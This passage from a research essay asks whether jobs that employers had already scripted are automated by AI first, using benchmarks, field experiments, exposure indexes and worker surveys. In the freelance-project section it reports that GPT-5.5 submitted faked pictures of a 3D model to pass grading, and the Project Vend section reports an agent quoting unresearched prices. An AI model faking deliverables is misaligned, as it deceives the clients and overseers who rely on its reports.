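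The overall figures understate how well the models would do at a refund desk, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only questions, the nine best models passed between 83% and 97% of the groups. An employer will compare an agent with its staff, who also make mistakes. Human testers working with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the basic questions correctly, which is below GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for single answers. But a call center that handles 10,000 refunds a day and gets 2% of them wrong still has 200 errors a day to find and correct, which gives it a reason to keep people on the job after the agent can handle most requests.

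### Job interviews from a shared guide

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment in the Philippines with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff. The firm gave an AI voice agent the structured interview guide its recruiters already used, with the topics in the same order. The guide covers up to 14 topics, from the applicant's location and working hours to career goals, experience and education, and recruiters can adapt their follow-up questions. Between March and June 2025, the firm randomly assigned about 40,000 applications to the agent and 13,600 to human recruiters. Human recruiters reviewed all the interviews and made every hiring decision.

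In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received job offers, compared with 8.70% in the human group. Applicants in the AI group were also more likely to start a job and still have it a month later (5.42% compared with 4.62%). Only 15% of the recruiters who answered a survey had expected the AI interviews to lead to more offers.

The AI covered a median of nine topics, and the recruiters covered five. This is partly because the AI kept to the guide more closely, but recruiters also ended more interviews early because the applicant did not meet a basic requirement, which is a sensible reason to stop. The AI broke down in 7% of interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to talk to an AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI interviews, so the firm did not save all the time recruiters had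 spent on the telephone.

This fits the prediction that AI takes over the scripted part of a job first, since the AI did the interviews while people still decided whom to hire. It does not show that the guide made the AI successful, because both groups used the guide. The developer had also trained the model on thousands of earlier interviews, and the model may have learned things from them that the guide left out. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labor market and one type of job.

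### A shop that got its procedures later

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the procedures came after the automation. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes Claudius's original instructions to make a profit, avoid bankruptcy and not order much more stock than the machine could hold. Claudius lost money and, among other things, quoted low prices and optimistic delivery dates for products it had not researched.

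For the second phase, Anthropic required the agent to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Prices and waits both increased but became more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the imposed procedures "among the most impactful changes" and compares them to the checklists that help employees avoid familiar mistakes.

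We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the procedures, because Anthropic also switched to newer models and added tools over the same period, including one that showed Claudius what it had paid for its stock, and ran no comparison shop. Adding an AI manager helped little, because it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The procedures also didn't cover every situation. Claudius was ready to agree on a fixed price for a future delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

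Anthropic gave an agent the job of running this shop before anyone had scripted it, and wrote the procedures afterwards in response to the agent's mistakes. This order of events is the more useful evidence here.

### Writing the script at the time of automation

In most of these comparisons, agents could do more than half the work without a script. In SkillsBench, they succeeded about two-thirds as often without a skill as with one. On τ-bench's shop tasks, GPT-4o did over 90% as well without the policy as with it, but on the airline tasks it did only a third as well. How much a script helps therefore seems to depend mainly on how many of the rules are specific to the company.

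Companies do not need to have written those rules down years in advance. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public and partner collections in the spring of 2026, up from 37,000 in January. Half of the main instruction files they examined were shorter than about two pages (5 kilobytes). Many were mediocre, and the average quality score was 6.2 out of 12, but they show that writing instructions for an agent takes much less work than programming the same rules.

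Someone who knows the work still has to write the skills. When Li and colleagues had agents write their own, the agents did 8 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. In the attempts the researchers examined, agents often either never opened the skills they had written or relied on mistakes in them. This may change, because better models now exist and researchers are developing methods for agents to improve their skills, as in *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026).

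For now, a company without a script for a job has to get from its staff much of the content for an agent's instructions that a company with a script already has on file. If the job has few rules of its own, this probably takes days or weeks, a short delay compared with the decades telephone companies took to replace their operators. It can take much longer if managers have never agreed on the rules. A shop that has always left refunds to each clerk's discretion must decide on a policy before it can give one to an agent, whereas a shop with an old refund manual has already settled most of those questions. Where the rules are not in dispute, prior scripting should have much less effect on when a job is automated than it did when programmers had to code every rule.

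## How language models learn work nobody scripted

In τ-bench and SkillsBench, agents could often do the work without a written procedure, so they must have learned it some other way. To teach a model a job that has no script, developers mainly either train it on records of people doing the job well or let it attempt the job many times and reward the attempts that pass a check. If these methods work about as well as a written procedure, when a job is automated may depend mostly on whether it leaves records and whether its results are easy to check.

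### Learning from recorded chats

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. An average chat takes about 40 minutes. Agents spend much of that time working out what is wrong, so a fixed script could cover only part of the job.

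A supplier further trained a version of OpenAI's GPT on a large set of customer service chats. It labeled the chats with their results, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took, and marked those by agents their company considered top performers. The tool follows a live chat and suggests replies to the agent, along with links to the company's technical documents. The agent can use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

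After a small trial in August 2020, the company introduced the tool in stages, mostly over the following autumn and winter. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two people ran these sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. The share of a typical team with access rose from 5% in October to about 70% in January. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how agents' output changed after they got the tool with how it changed over the same months for agents without it. Their data cover 5,172 agents and 3 million chats.

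The tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, or about 0.3 on an average of 2. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved did not change measurably. Managers chose who went to training first, so they could have favored weak or strong agents. However, the gain was at least as large when the researchers used the date an agent's team began, and it was similar in the August trial, which assigned the tool at random.

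The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. The top agents also solved a slightly smaller share of their chats and got slightly lower ratings, perhaps because they accepted the tool's adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also suggests that such tools can disrupt top agents' work. New agents learned much faster with the tool. Those with two months' experience did as well as agents without the tool who had more than six months' experience.

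This is what one would expect if the tool passed on the habits of top agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by measuring how similar the wording of high-skill and low-skill agents was, on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity rose from 0.55 to 0.61 among agents with the tool and stayed flat among the rest. For comparison, an agent's own chats from one month to the next scored 0.67 before the tool arrived. The researchers call the rise only suggestive, because wording also depends on what customers ask. During outages of the tool, agents who had followed its suggestions closely were still faster than before they had it, while those who had mostly ignored it were not, so the first group had probably learned something.

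Managers had failed to teach these habits. In weekly coaching sessions, they often told agents to reduce their handling time without explaining how. The best agents knew how to do it. They asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis, for instance, which took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong problem. If the model learned this from their chats, then a model can learn from recorded conversations instead of written rules, and can even pick up tacit knowledge that a script leaves out.

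Records are an imperfect substitute. The tool only advised people, who followed 38% of its suggestions on average. It relied on the company's documents as well as past chats, and it made no suggestion when it had seen too few similar cases. Records also describe the past. When a tax rule changes, a manager can tell every agent the same day, but a model trained on old chats will keep suggesting the old answer until somebody retrains it or gives it the new rule in writing.

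The tool saved the most time, about 14%, on moderately rare problems. On the most common ones, such as payroll and account access, it saved about 10%, probably because even a new agent knows how to reset a password. A company that wanted to replace its agents would probably start with the common problems, because the model has the most examples of them. So AI may help agents least with the problems that are easiest to automate.

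### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding good results. With "verifiable rewards", a program decides whether the result is good, for instance by checking a sum or running code.

Suppose a developer has a model make eight attempts at writing code that sorts invoices by date. A test program runs all eight, and two work. Each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each reward, which gives 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. The training software then uses these numbers to adjust the model so that the successful attempts become more likely and the failed ones less likely. The developer repeats this over a very large number of tasks and never has to specify the steps for solving them.

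If all eight attempts fail, all eight numbers are zero and the model learns nothing. So it has to succeed occasionally from the start, and its earlier training on human text usually makes that possible. After that, it can in principle become better than any of the people it learned from.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimated which American occupations suit this kind of training. They took 17,951 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation, and had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judge each one. Tasks that need a body, 43.9% of the total, scored zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight criteria:

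| Criterion | Easy to train | Hard to train |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | Experts disagree about the result |
| Simulation | A digital copy of the task is cheap | The task needs live markets or real people |
| Available information | All of it is digital and structured | Important parts are tacit |
| Variety | Every case has the same structure | Every case is different |
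| Length | One decision | Dozens of decisions that depend on each other |
| Feedback | Immediate, after each step | Rare, late and only on the whole |
| Tools | Software that accepts text commands | Software that needs a mouse and screen |
| Output | A finished product to grade | Quality lies in a process or relationship |

A task's score is its average rating converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

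Score = (average rating − 1) / 9 × 100

A task with an average rating of 7.75, for example, scores 75. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. The rating also depends on who does the task, so drafting a letter is rated easier to train when it is a legal secretary's task than when it is a chief executive's.

Data entry keyers scored highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Travel agents, tax preparers and insurance claims clerks were also in the top ten. Dishwashers, cleaners and stonemasons scored zero. Two other language models produced almost the same ranking, with correlations of about 0.97, but nobody has yet compared the index with what companies actually automate.

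Most of the jobs at the top of this list consist of applying rules, which fits the scripting prediction, but the criteria partly build in that result. Scripts make cases more alike, and the index scores tasks higher when their cases are alike. The criteria also overlap so heavily that a single common factor accounts for 69% of the variation in the ratings. Tasks with uniform cases tend to be easy to check, so we can't use the index to determine whether uniformity or ease of checking matters more. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations scored highest, at 56, just ahead of office and administrative work, at 53. We should expect roughly this ranking if ease of checking matters and scripting does not.

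Across all occupations, the index correlates at 0.91 with the best-known measure of exposure, by Eloundou and colleagues, which rates tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take. Most of this agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both. Among the remaining tasks, the correlation is only 0.38. Writers, physicists and chief executives rank higher on exposure, because a model can save them time but nobody can easily check or simulate what they produce. Power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers rank higher on the new index, because they produce little text but their instruments quickly show whether a decision worked. They also follow strict procedures, so a forecast based on trainability supports the scripting prediction somewhat more than one based on text does.

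People may keep doing a task even when a model could easily be trained to do it. Building a practice environment costs about the same whether ten people do the job or ten million, so developers have little reason to build one for a rare job.

### Programming

Programming is the clearest case of a job that AI learned without a script. A script sets out the steps of a job, but a programmer's instructions usually describe what the software should do and leave open how to write it. A test then shows whether the software does it, however it was written.

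Models learned enough from published code and manuals to write working programs some of the time, and automatic tests then made reinforcement learning possible. By late 2026 the results were strong. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of software engineering, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a change is good enough to add to a real open-source project. Automatic tests can miss much of what a project's maintainers care about, such as whether others will be able to understand the code later. Programmers also rank near the top of Anthropic's measure of observed exposure.

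So AI can automate much of a job without a script, but programming does not prove that scripts make no difference, because it has nearly every other advantage. It consists of text, leaves records, is easy to check and pays well. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per attempt at FrontierCode tasks at one of its high settings, which is less than an hour of a programmer's time costs. AI companies also employ many programmers, so they had their own reasons to automate this work early. A scripted job with the same advantages might have been automated even faster.

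### Freelance projects

Much freelance work has no script and no automatic test either. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done and agreed to sell as samples. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, video and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files for each project, and trained people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

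Mazeika and colleagues first considered grading each project against its own list of requirements. They found that a design could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked the graders for an overall judgment instead.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organizations behind the test. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

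Better models explain only part of the increase. The Decoder reports that in the July round, agents had up to 24 hours per project and more than thirty professional programs. A second agent also reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Still, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is very fast for work without a script.

Progress is also fast on work that is hard to check automatically. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, describes a trial of AI graders in place of the human ones, in which the AI graders overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the model. Progress on such projects suggests that models can learn a job that has no automatic check of its own. Some of the ability probably carries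 over from programming, since an agent can produce a floor plan or an animation by writing code.

These results do not show that unscripted work is as easy to automate as scripted work. Agents given written procedures in SOP-Bench did far better than the best agent did on freelance projects a few months later. But the freelance projects were also much longer, so the written procedures may not explain the difference. The freelance test also leaves out projects that involve talking to people, and every brief contains all the information the agent needs, which real clients' briefs often don't.

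Models have done less well in tests on other unscripted work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

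### Does scripting matter because it produces records?

A defender of the scripting prediction could still argue that scripts matter indirectly. Employers who script calls often record them too, so scripted workplaces may keep the most recordings and scores. Call centers fit this argument well. The company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied already tracked agents' chat times, solved problems and customer ratings, and its AI supplier used some of these measures to train the model.

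But scripts and records often occur separately. The British Post Office told its operators which phrases to use in 1909, long before anyone could have stored millions of telephone calls. A fast-food chain may script and time every movement of its cooks without keeping anything a language model could learn from. The software company's chats left a record because the agents typed them. Programmers keep a history of every change to their code so that several people can work on it and undo mistakes. In these cases, whether a record exists depends more on the medium and on practical needs than on whether anyone scripted the work.

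A very strict script could make the records less useful. The support tool learned from the differences between good agents and average ones. If every agent had typed the same sentences, the model could have learned little from the chats beyond the script itself. A script does make a conversation easier to score, because everyone knows what it was supposed to achieve. Scores may be harder to obtain than recordings. A clinic could record thousands of therapy sessions, for example, but therapists would disagree about which ones had gone well.

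Employers can start recording work when they decide to automate it, just as they can write instructions for an agent then. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite news reports that Meta has begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents, and that OpenAI expects AI systems to learn from recordings of professionals' daily work. Startups are building imitation offices, with an email inbox and a web browser, where a model can practice a whole job. Many of these jobs have never had a script. If these methods spread, a long history of records will also give an employer less of a head start.

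A good test would compare unscripted work that an employer records and scores, such as technical support by chat, with scripted work that nobody records, such as taking orders at a counter. If records matter more than scripts, AI should take over the chat support first. No study seems to have made this comparison across many jobs, but technical support and programming suggest that scored records or automatic tests can mostly make up for a missing script. The main exception is arbitrary company rules, such as an airline's baggage allowance. A model can read such a rule in one sentence but might need many recorded conversations to work it out.

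## AI exposure and use in routine and non-routine jobs

A rule about scripted jobs should hold across hundreds of occupations, not just programming and technical support. Economists have two kinds of data with that coverage: ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up, and evidence of which tasks people use one for. Nobody collected either to study scripting, but the jobs they cover differ widely in how much of the work somebody else dictates.

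### From task scores to an occupation's exposure

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the exposure scores that most later studies use or adapt. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each one takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if an ordinary chat program is enough, 0.5 if the model would need additional software built around it, and 0 if neither would save that much time. Some of the scores come from people who knew OpenAI's models well but mostly didn't know the occupations, and others from GPT-4.

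An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of its tasks' scores, with tasks labeled "core" in O*NET counting double. The following example of a hotel receptionist is hypothetical.

| Task | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer guests' emails (core) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Change bookings in the hotel's system (core) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Check passports and hand over keys (core) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
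| Write notices for the lobby (supplemental) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry luggage (supplemental) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | | 4 |

The receptionist's exposure is 4/8, or 0.5. It would be the same whether the hotel prescribed every sentence of the emails or let the receptionist write them freely, because O*NET describes the task in the same words either way.

Very different jobs can therefore score high. In GPT-4's ratings, mathematicians scored highest, at 100%, and correspondence clerks scored 95.2%. Braverman described these clerks as answering letters with prewritten replies.

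### Routine work in the American and Chinese scores

Eloundou and colleagues also compared their scores with older measures of routine work. Besides the single index of routine task intensity, economists use two indexes that Daron Acemoglu and David Autor published in 2011, one for routine cognitive work and one for routine manual work. The cognitive index is fairly close to a measure of scripting because it combines O*NET ratings of how important it is to repeat the same tasks and to be exact, and of how much the job is structured for the worker.

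Across 680 occupations, jobs one standard deviation higher on the cognitive index scored 3.6 points higher on exposure when humans did the rating and 6.6 points higher when GPT-4 did. The exposure scale runs from 0 to 100, with an average around 30. Jobs one standard deviation higher on the manual index scored about 11 points lower in both sets of ratings. These estimates control for pay and several other measures, such as how closely a job's tasks match patents for software and robots. Among otherwise similar jobs, routine mental work is associated with somewhat more exposure, which supports the scripting prediction, but routine physical work is associated with less exposure, by a larger margin.

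A simpler comparison is less favorable to the prediction. In human ratings, occupations that need at most three months' preparation had an average exposure of 6. The next group, which includes bank tellers and customer service representatives, averaged 16, and occupations that usually need a bachelor's degree averaged 47. Employers mostly script jobs that need little training, and many of those jobs are physical.

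In *Large language models at work in China's labor market*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to 1,606 Chinese occupations. China's official dictionary does not divide occupations into tasks, so they had three language models each score every job description as a whole, eight times. The models also scored Acemoglu and Autor's categories of work. Non-routine analytical work scored as the most exposed. Routine manual work was also considerably exposed, while interpersonal and non-routine physical work were less so. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models depart from the older pattern in which computers mainly took over routine tasks.

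This result conflicts with the American one less than it seems to, because Chen and colleagues compared whole categories of jobs, while Eloundou and colleagues estimated the effect of routine work on exposure among jobs that were alike in other measured ways. Analysts can be more exposed than clerks on average even if, between two similar office jobs, the more routine one is more exposed.

The finding on routine manual work is harder to reconcile with the American scores, and a chat program seems unlikely to halve the time such work takes. The Chinese scores are also noisy. Scores from any two of the three models correlated only weakly across detailed occupations (0.19 to 0.29), although the models' average correlated at 0.65 with human experts' judgment of broader groups. The result for analytical work is more believable because it matches the high exposure of educated workers in the United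 States.

### Ratings that come close to scripting

Four O*NET ratings approximate whether an employer dictates a worker's words or steps, but no O*NET rating measures this directly. ESDC's *Work Context*, a list of definitions from Canada's employment department, describes items very similar to these four.

| Rating | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Structured versus unstructured work | Whether the job sets the worker's tasks, priorities and goals | Method. A programmer may be told which feature to build and still choose how to write it. |
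| Freedom to make decisions | Whether the worker can decide without supervision | Written rules. A night nurse may have no supervisor nearby and still follow a protocol. |
| Repetition | Whether the worker does the same physical or mental activity over and over | Who sets the steps. A proofreader repeats one activity all day, but nobody dictates the corrections. |
| Exactness | Whether the work has to be exact or accurate | Whether there is a script. Programmers must be exact, while a small slip in a scripted greeting does no harm. |

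Repetition also misses scripts that people rarely use, such as a pilot's checklist for an engine fire. Exactness is probably the worst of the four for this purpose, because it would classify much expert work as scripted.

The ratings come from people's impressions of a job. Workers fill in O*NET's *Work Context Questionnaire* about their current job, and experts on an occupation fill in another version. The published rating is an average for the whole occupation. A bank's telephone agent who reads from a screen and a support agent who spends 40 minutes diagnosing a software problem can both count as customer service representatives. If AI took over the bank agent's calls first, researchers could not tell from the national ratings whether the script had anything to do with it.

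Averaging several ratings, as Acemoglu and Autor did, removes some of these errors. Employers' documents from before late 2022 would give a better measure, such as the share of a call-center agent's working time that a script covered.

### Observed exposure

Observed exposure measures actual use at work. To calculate it, Anthropic matches anonymized conversations with its Claude models to O*NET tasks and adds the traffic from companies that have built Claude into their own software. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the calculation:

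1. A task scores 0 if Anthropic's sample contains fewer than 100 work-related uses of Claude for it, which is about 0.0025% of the traffic.
2. It also scores 0 if Eloundou and colleagues gave it a 0, however often people use Claude for it.
3. Any other task scores between 0.5 and 1. It gets 0.5 if people only use Claude to help them and 1 if Claude does the task by itself.
4. The occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the estimated time that workers spend on each.

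Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the day on address changes, 30% on disputed claims, and 20% on filing paper. Claude handles address changes alone elsewhere, only helps with drafting for disputed claims, and isn't used for filing paper. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 65%.

According to Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026), computer programmers had the highest score (74.5%), followed by customer service representatives (70.1%), data entry keyers (67.1%), medical record specialists (66.7%), and market research analysts and marketing specialists (64.8%). Three of these five occupations consist largely of applying rules to standard cases, while programmers and market researchers have much more freedom. Thirty percent of American workers are in occupations that scored zero, such as cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

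AI still has little recorded use in most of the tasks it could feasibly do. By Eloundou and colleagues' scores, potential exposure is 94% in computing and mathematics and 90% in office and administrative work, but observed exposure had reached only a little over a third of that in both groups. If scripting greatly sped up adoption, office work should be well ahead of computing on this measure, but the two are about even. Sales had reached 43% of its potential, and architecture and engineering 5%. Programming and engineering are both skilled and loosely scripted, so something other than scripting must explain the large difference between them.

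### Four occupations compared

To separate the effect of scripting from that of text-based work, the table gives the observed exposure of one occupation for each combination.

| | Mostly text or speech | Mostly physical |
|---|---|---|
| **Scripted** | Customer service representatives: 70.1% | Cooks: 0% |
| **Unscripted** | Computer programmers: 74.5% | Motorcycle mechanics: 0% |

O*NET sets no level at which a job counts as scripted, so the labels "scripted" and "unscripted" are judgments based on what its ratings are meant to capture. Cooks are the most doubtful case, because a fast-food cook follows a timed sequence while a restaurant cook may follow almost no script.

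Text occupations score at least 70 points higher than physical ones, while scripted occupations score no higher than unscripted ones. These four occupations are enough to show that a script is neither sufficient nor necessary for heavy use of AI, since cooks do scripted work and score zero, while programmers do unscripted work and score high.

They are not enough to show that scripting has no effect. Other factors favor AI use in programming, including automatic tests and high pay, so customer service might have scored well below programming without its scripts. The physical column can't show whether scripting matters, because a language model can't fry an egg or change a tire even with a script. Testing scripting in physical work would require data on robots. A zero also means only that no task passed the threshold. Mechanics' questions to Claude about wiring faults would appear in the data,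 but perhaps fewer than a hundred times.

The gap of 4.4 points between programmers and customer service is too small to interpret. The data cover a single company's products, which are especially popular with programmers. The two scores also reflect different kinds of use. Anthropic attributes the customer service score to growing traffic from companies' own software, so that traffic likely includes systems that answer customers directly, which is closer to automation than a programmer asking for help. And the table is a snapshot, so it can't show which job AI entered first.

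### Workers who choose to use AI

Surveys don't depend on one company's customers. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analyzed interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most conducted in the first half of 2024. Interviewers asked people whether their work involved using AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", giving ChatGPT as one example. Only 12% said they did.

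AI exposure predicted AI use very well. In the least exposed fifth of jobs, 1.5% of workers used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with a 10.1 percentage point increase in use. About half of this difference (4.9 points) remained after Henseke controlled for education, computer use, industry and other characteristics.

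Henseke then examined whether routine work strengthens this link, using a model that looks like this without its control variables:

Use = b₁ × exposure + b₂ × routine + b₃ × (exposure × routine)

If exposure were more strongly linked to AI use in routine jobs, b₃ would be positive. The model compares workers within the same broad occupation, so the estimate does not simply reflect differences between, say, clerks and lawyers. With other job features included, the estimate was −0.5 percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its margin of error rules out a strengthening of more than about 0.3 points. Abstract work, such as solving problems and making difficult decisions, strengthened the link by 1.9 points, and having a say in how the workplace is run strengthened it by 1.6.

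"Routine" here means that workers described their tasks as monotonous or repetitive. Henseke's measure of discretion over the order, method and speed of work is closer to the opposite of scripting. Alone, discretion strengthened the link between AI exposure and use by 1.7 points, but this fell to an insignificant 0.4 once the model included the other features. Workers with more discretion did use AI more in exposed jobs, but apparently because their work also tended to be more abstract and they had more influence at work.

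These results concern workers who choose to use a tool, not employers who replace workers. A telephone agent who must read from a screen has little chance to consult ChatGPT and would answer "no", even if the company's chatbot already handled half of its customers. If the chatbot took over the whole job, the agent would drop out of the survey or appear in it under a new occupation. A strict script can make it harder for a worker to use AI and easier for the employer to automate the job, but this survey could detect only the first effect. The results therefore count against the idea that scripting speeds up workers' own adoption, but they provide very little evidence about automation.

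### Which workers use AI for which tasks

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) collected more recent and more detailed American data for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by adding questions about AI to a national survey of working-age adults. Respondents give their occupation, see its ten most important O*NET activities, and mark which ones they perform, then which of those AI regularly helps them complete. Nearly 14,000 workers took part between August 2025 and May 2026.

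*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), a summary the researchers first wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that 45% of workers used AI for their jobs by May 2026. The rate was around 80% or higher among programmers but 7.6% among receptionists and information clerks, who often work from set questions and answers. Among medical secretaries it was 16.8%, although their exposure to AI predicted 61%. If scripted office work took up AI early, these two occupations should be among the heavier users, but both are well below the overall rate.

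Bick and colleagues suggest instead that privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes limit AI use in occupations that handle sensitive records, such as medical secretaries. Receptionists may use AI less because they mostly deal with people face to face. These explanations are plausible, but workers in both occupations also have little say over their tools, and the survey can't separate the reasons.

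Some workers used AI more than predicted, including 49.0% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, roughly twice the predicted rate, and 70.9% of special education teachers. The researchers suggest that workers with more freedom in how they do their jobs find uses not reflected in exposure scores. This explanation fits the teachers better than the laundry workers.

In more than 80% of occupations, at least one in five workers uses AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who perform them. Some exposure scores explain about half of the variation in AI use between occupations but poorly predict which individuals use it. People who have used AI for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks, so some of the apparent difference between jobs may come from who started early.

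The survey also gives a reason to be careful with observed exposure. Bick and colleagues argue that measures based on chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. For instance, a shopkeeper who asks Claude to word an apology to a customer could raise the score for customer service representatives.

### Autonomy and enjoyable tasks

The link between autonomy and AI use also appears within a single employer. In *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of one organization, mainly analysts, consultants and managers. Those with more autonomy had higher odds of using AI (odds ratio 1.22), as did those whose jobs required a wider range of skills (1.37). Among employees who already used AI, autonomy had no measurable link to how often they used it,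 but the range of skills did.

These effects are modest, and job features and worries about AI together explained very little of the variation in who used it. The survey also included few people with scripted jobs. Average autonomy was between 3.7 and 4.2 out of 5 at every level of seniority, so the study mostly compares people with a lot of autonomy to people with slightly more.

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks instead of jobs, asking 202 American workers about 171 computer-based tasks they knew well. Workers tended to associate the tasks more exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal contact and relationships. People seem unlikely to associate a task with freedom if an employer dictates every step, so this finding goes against the view that AI is mainly suited to scripted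 work.

However, Ranjit and colleagues measured exposure by how closely a task matches AI patents, and a patent records what an inventor wants to build, whether or not anyone uses it. Their sample also favored tasks with high estimated exposure. The result therefore shows which tasks are more exposed within a group that already suits AI, but not whether employers will automate those tasks or give workers better tools for them.

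### How the scoring method changes the ranking

Mouchel and colleagues tested how much exposure scores depend on the way researchers produce them. They had seven language models rescore 18,796 O*NET tasks using a 2026 description of what AI can do, recent news and research, and information about working conditions. They then adjusted the scores toward actual use of Claude. Scores rose from 0.53 to 0.86 for paralegals and from 0.50 to 0.89 for market research analysts, but fell from 0.96 to 0.21 for court reporters. Of 22 broad occupational groups, only the legal group and the business and finance group had higher scores than before. Office and administrative support had one of the largest drops.

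The overall order of occupations changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the old and new scores. Office work would still rank as more exposed than construction under the new method, but it might not rank above legal work. The comparison with legal work is the kind that matters for the question about scripting.

Much of the disagreement comes from the score of 0.5 for tasks that need additional software. No experiment can determine the right score, because it depends on how much to count software that still has to be built. If these tasks score 0, the invented receptionist's exposure falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and if they score 1, it rises to 0.625. In the original American data, 5.5 million workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5 if these tasks score 0, 36.2 million if they score 0.5, and 74.1 million if they score 1.

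This choice probably affects scripted office jobs more than most other jobs. Many consist of looking up and changing records in an employer's own system, which an ordinary chat program can't reach. If every task of a refund clerk requires such access, the clerk's exposure is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending only on the credit chosen. A low credit suited 2023, when few companies had connected a model to their records, but it will understate the exposure of these jobs as more companies do so.

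Even good exposure scores leave much of the pattern of use unexplained. In one of Mouchel and colleagues' test samples, the original scores rated 1,863 tasks as feasible, but only 257 of them had enough recorded use of Claude to count as used. In random pairs of one used and one unused task from this group, the original scores rank the used task higher about 54% of the time (counting ties as half), barely better than chance. The new scores do so 64% to 67% of the time. Exposure scores are good at excluding tasks that AI can't yet help with, but whether people use AI for a feasible task depends largely on other factors.

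## Which call center contacts AI handles

National data group very different kinds of customer service work into one occupation, so they can't show which kind AI takes over first. Call centers allow a closer look because a single company may handle thousands of contacts (calls, chats and emails) a day using the same technology and managers. It scripts some contacts word for word and others hardly at all. If prior scripting predicts automation, AI should take over the scripted contacts first.

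### How employers scripted calls

Call centers can script an agent's wording and decisions separately. Software can display sentences for the agent to read out. Decisions are scripted with a decision tree, written by managers, in which each answer from the customer determines the next step. An internet provider's tree might begin by asking whether the light on the router is green. If it isn't, the agent asks the customer to restart the router, and if it is, the agent tests the line. An agent can follow a tree closely in their own words, or read out a fixed greeting and then decide freely what to do.

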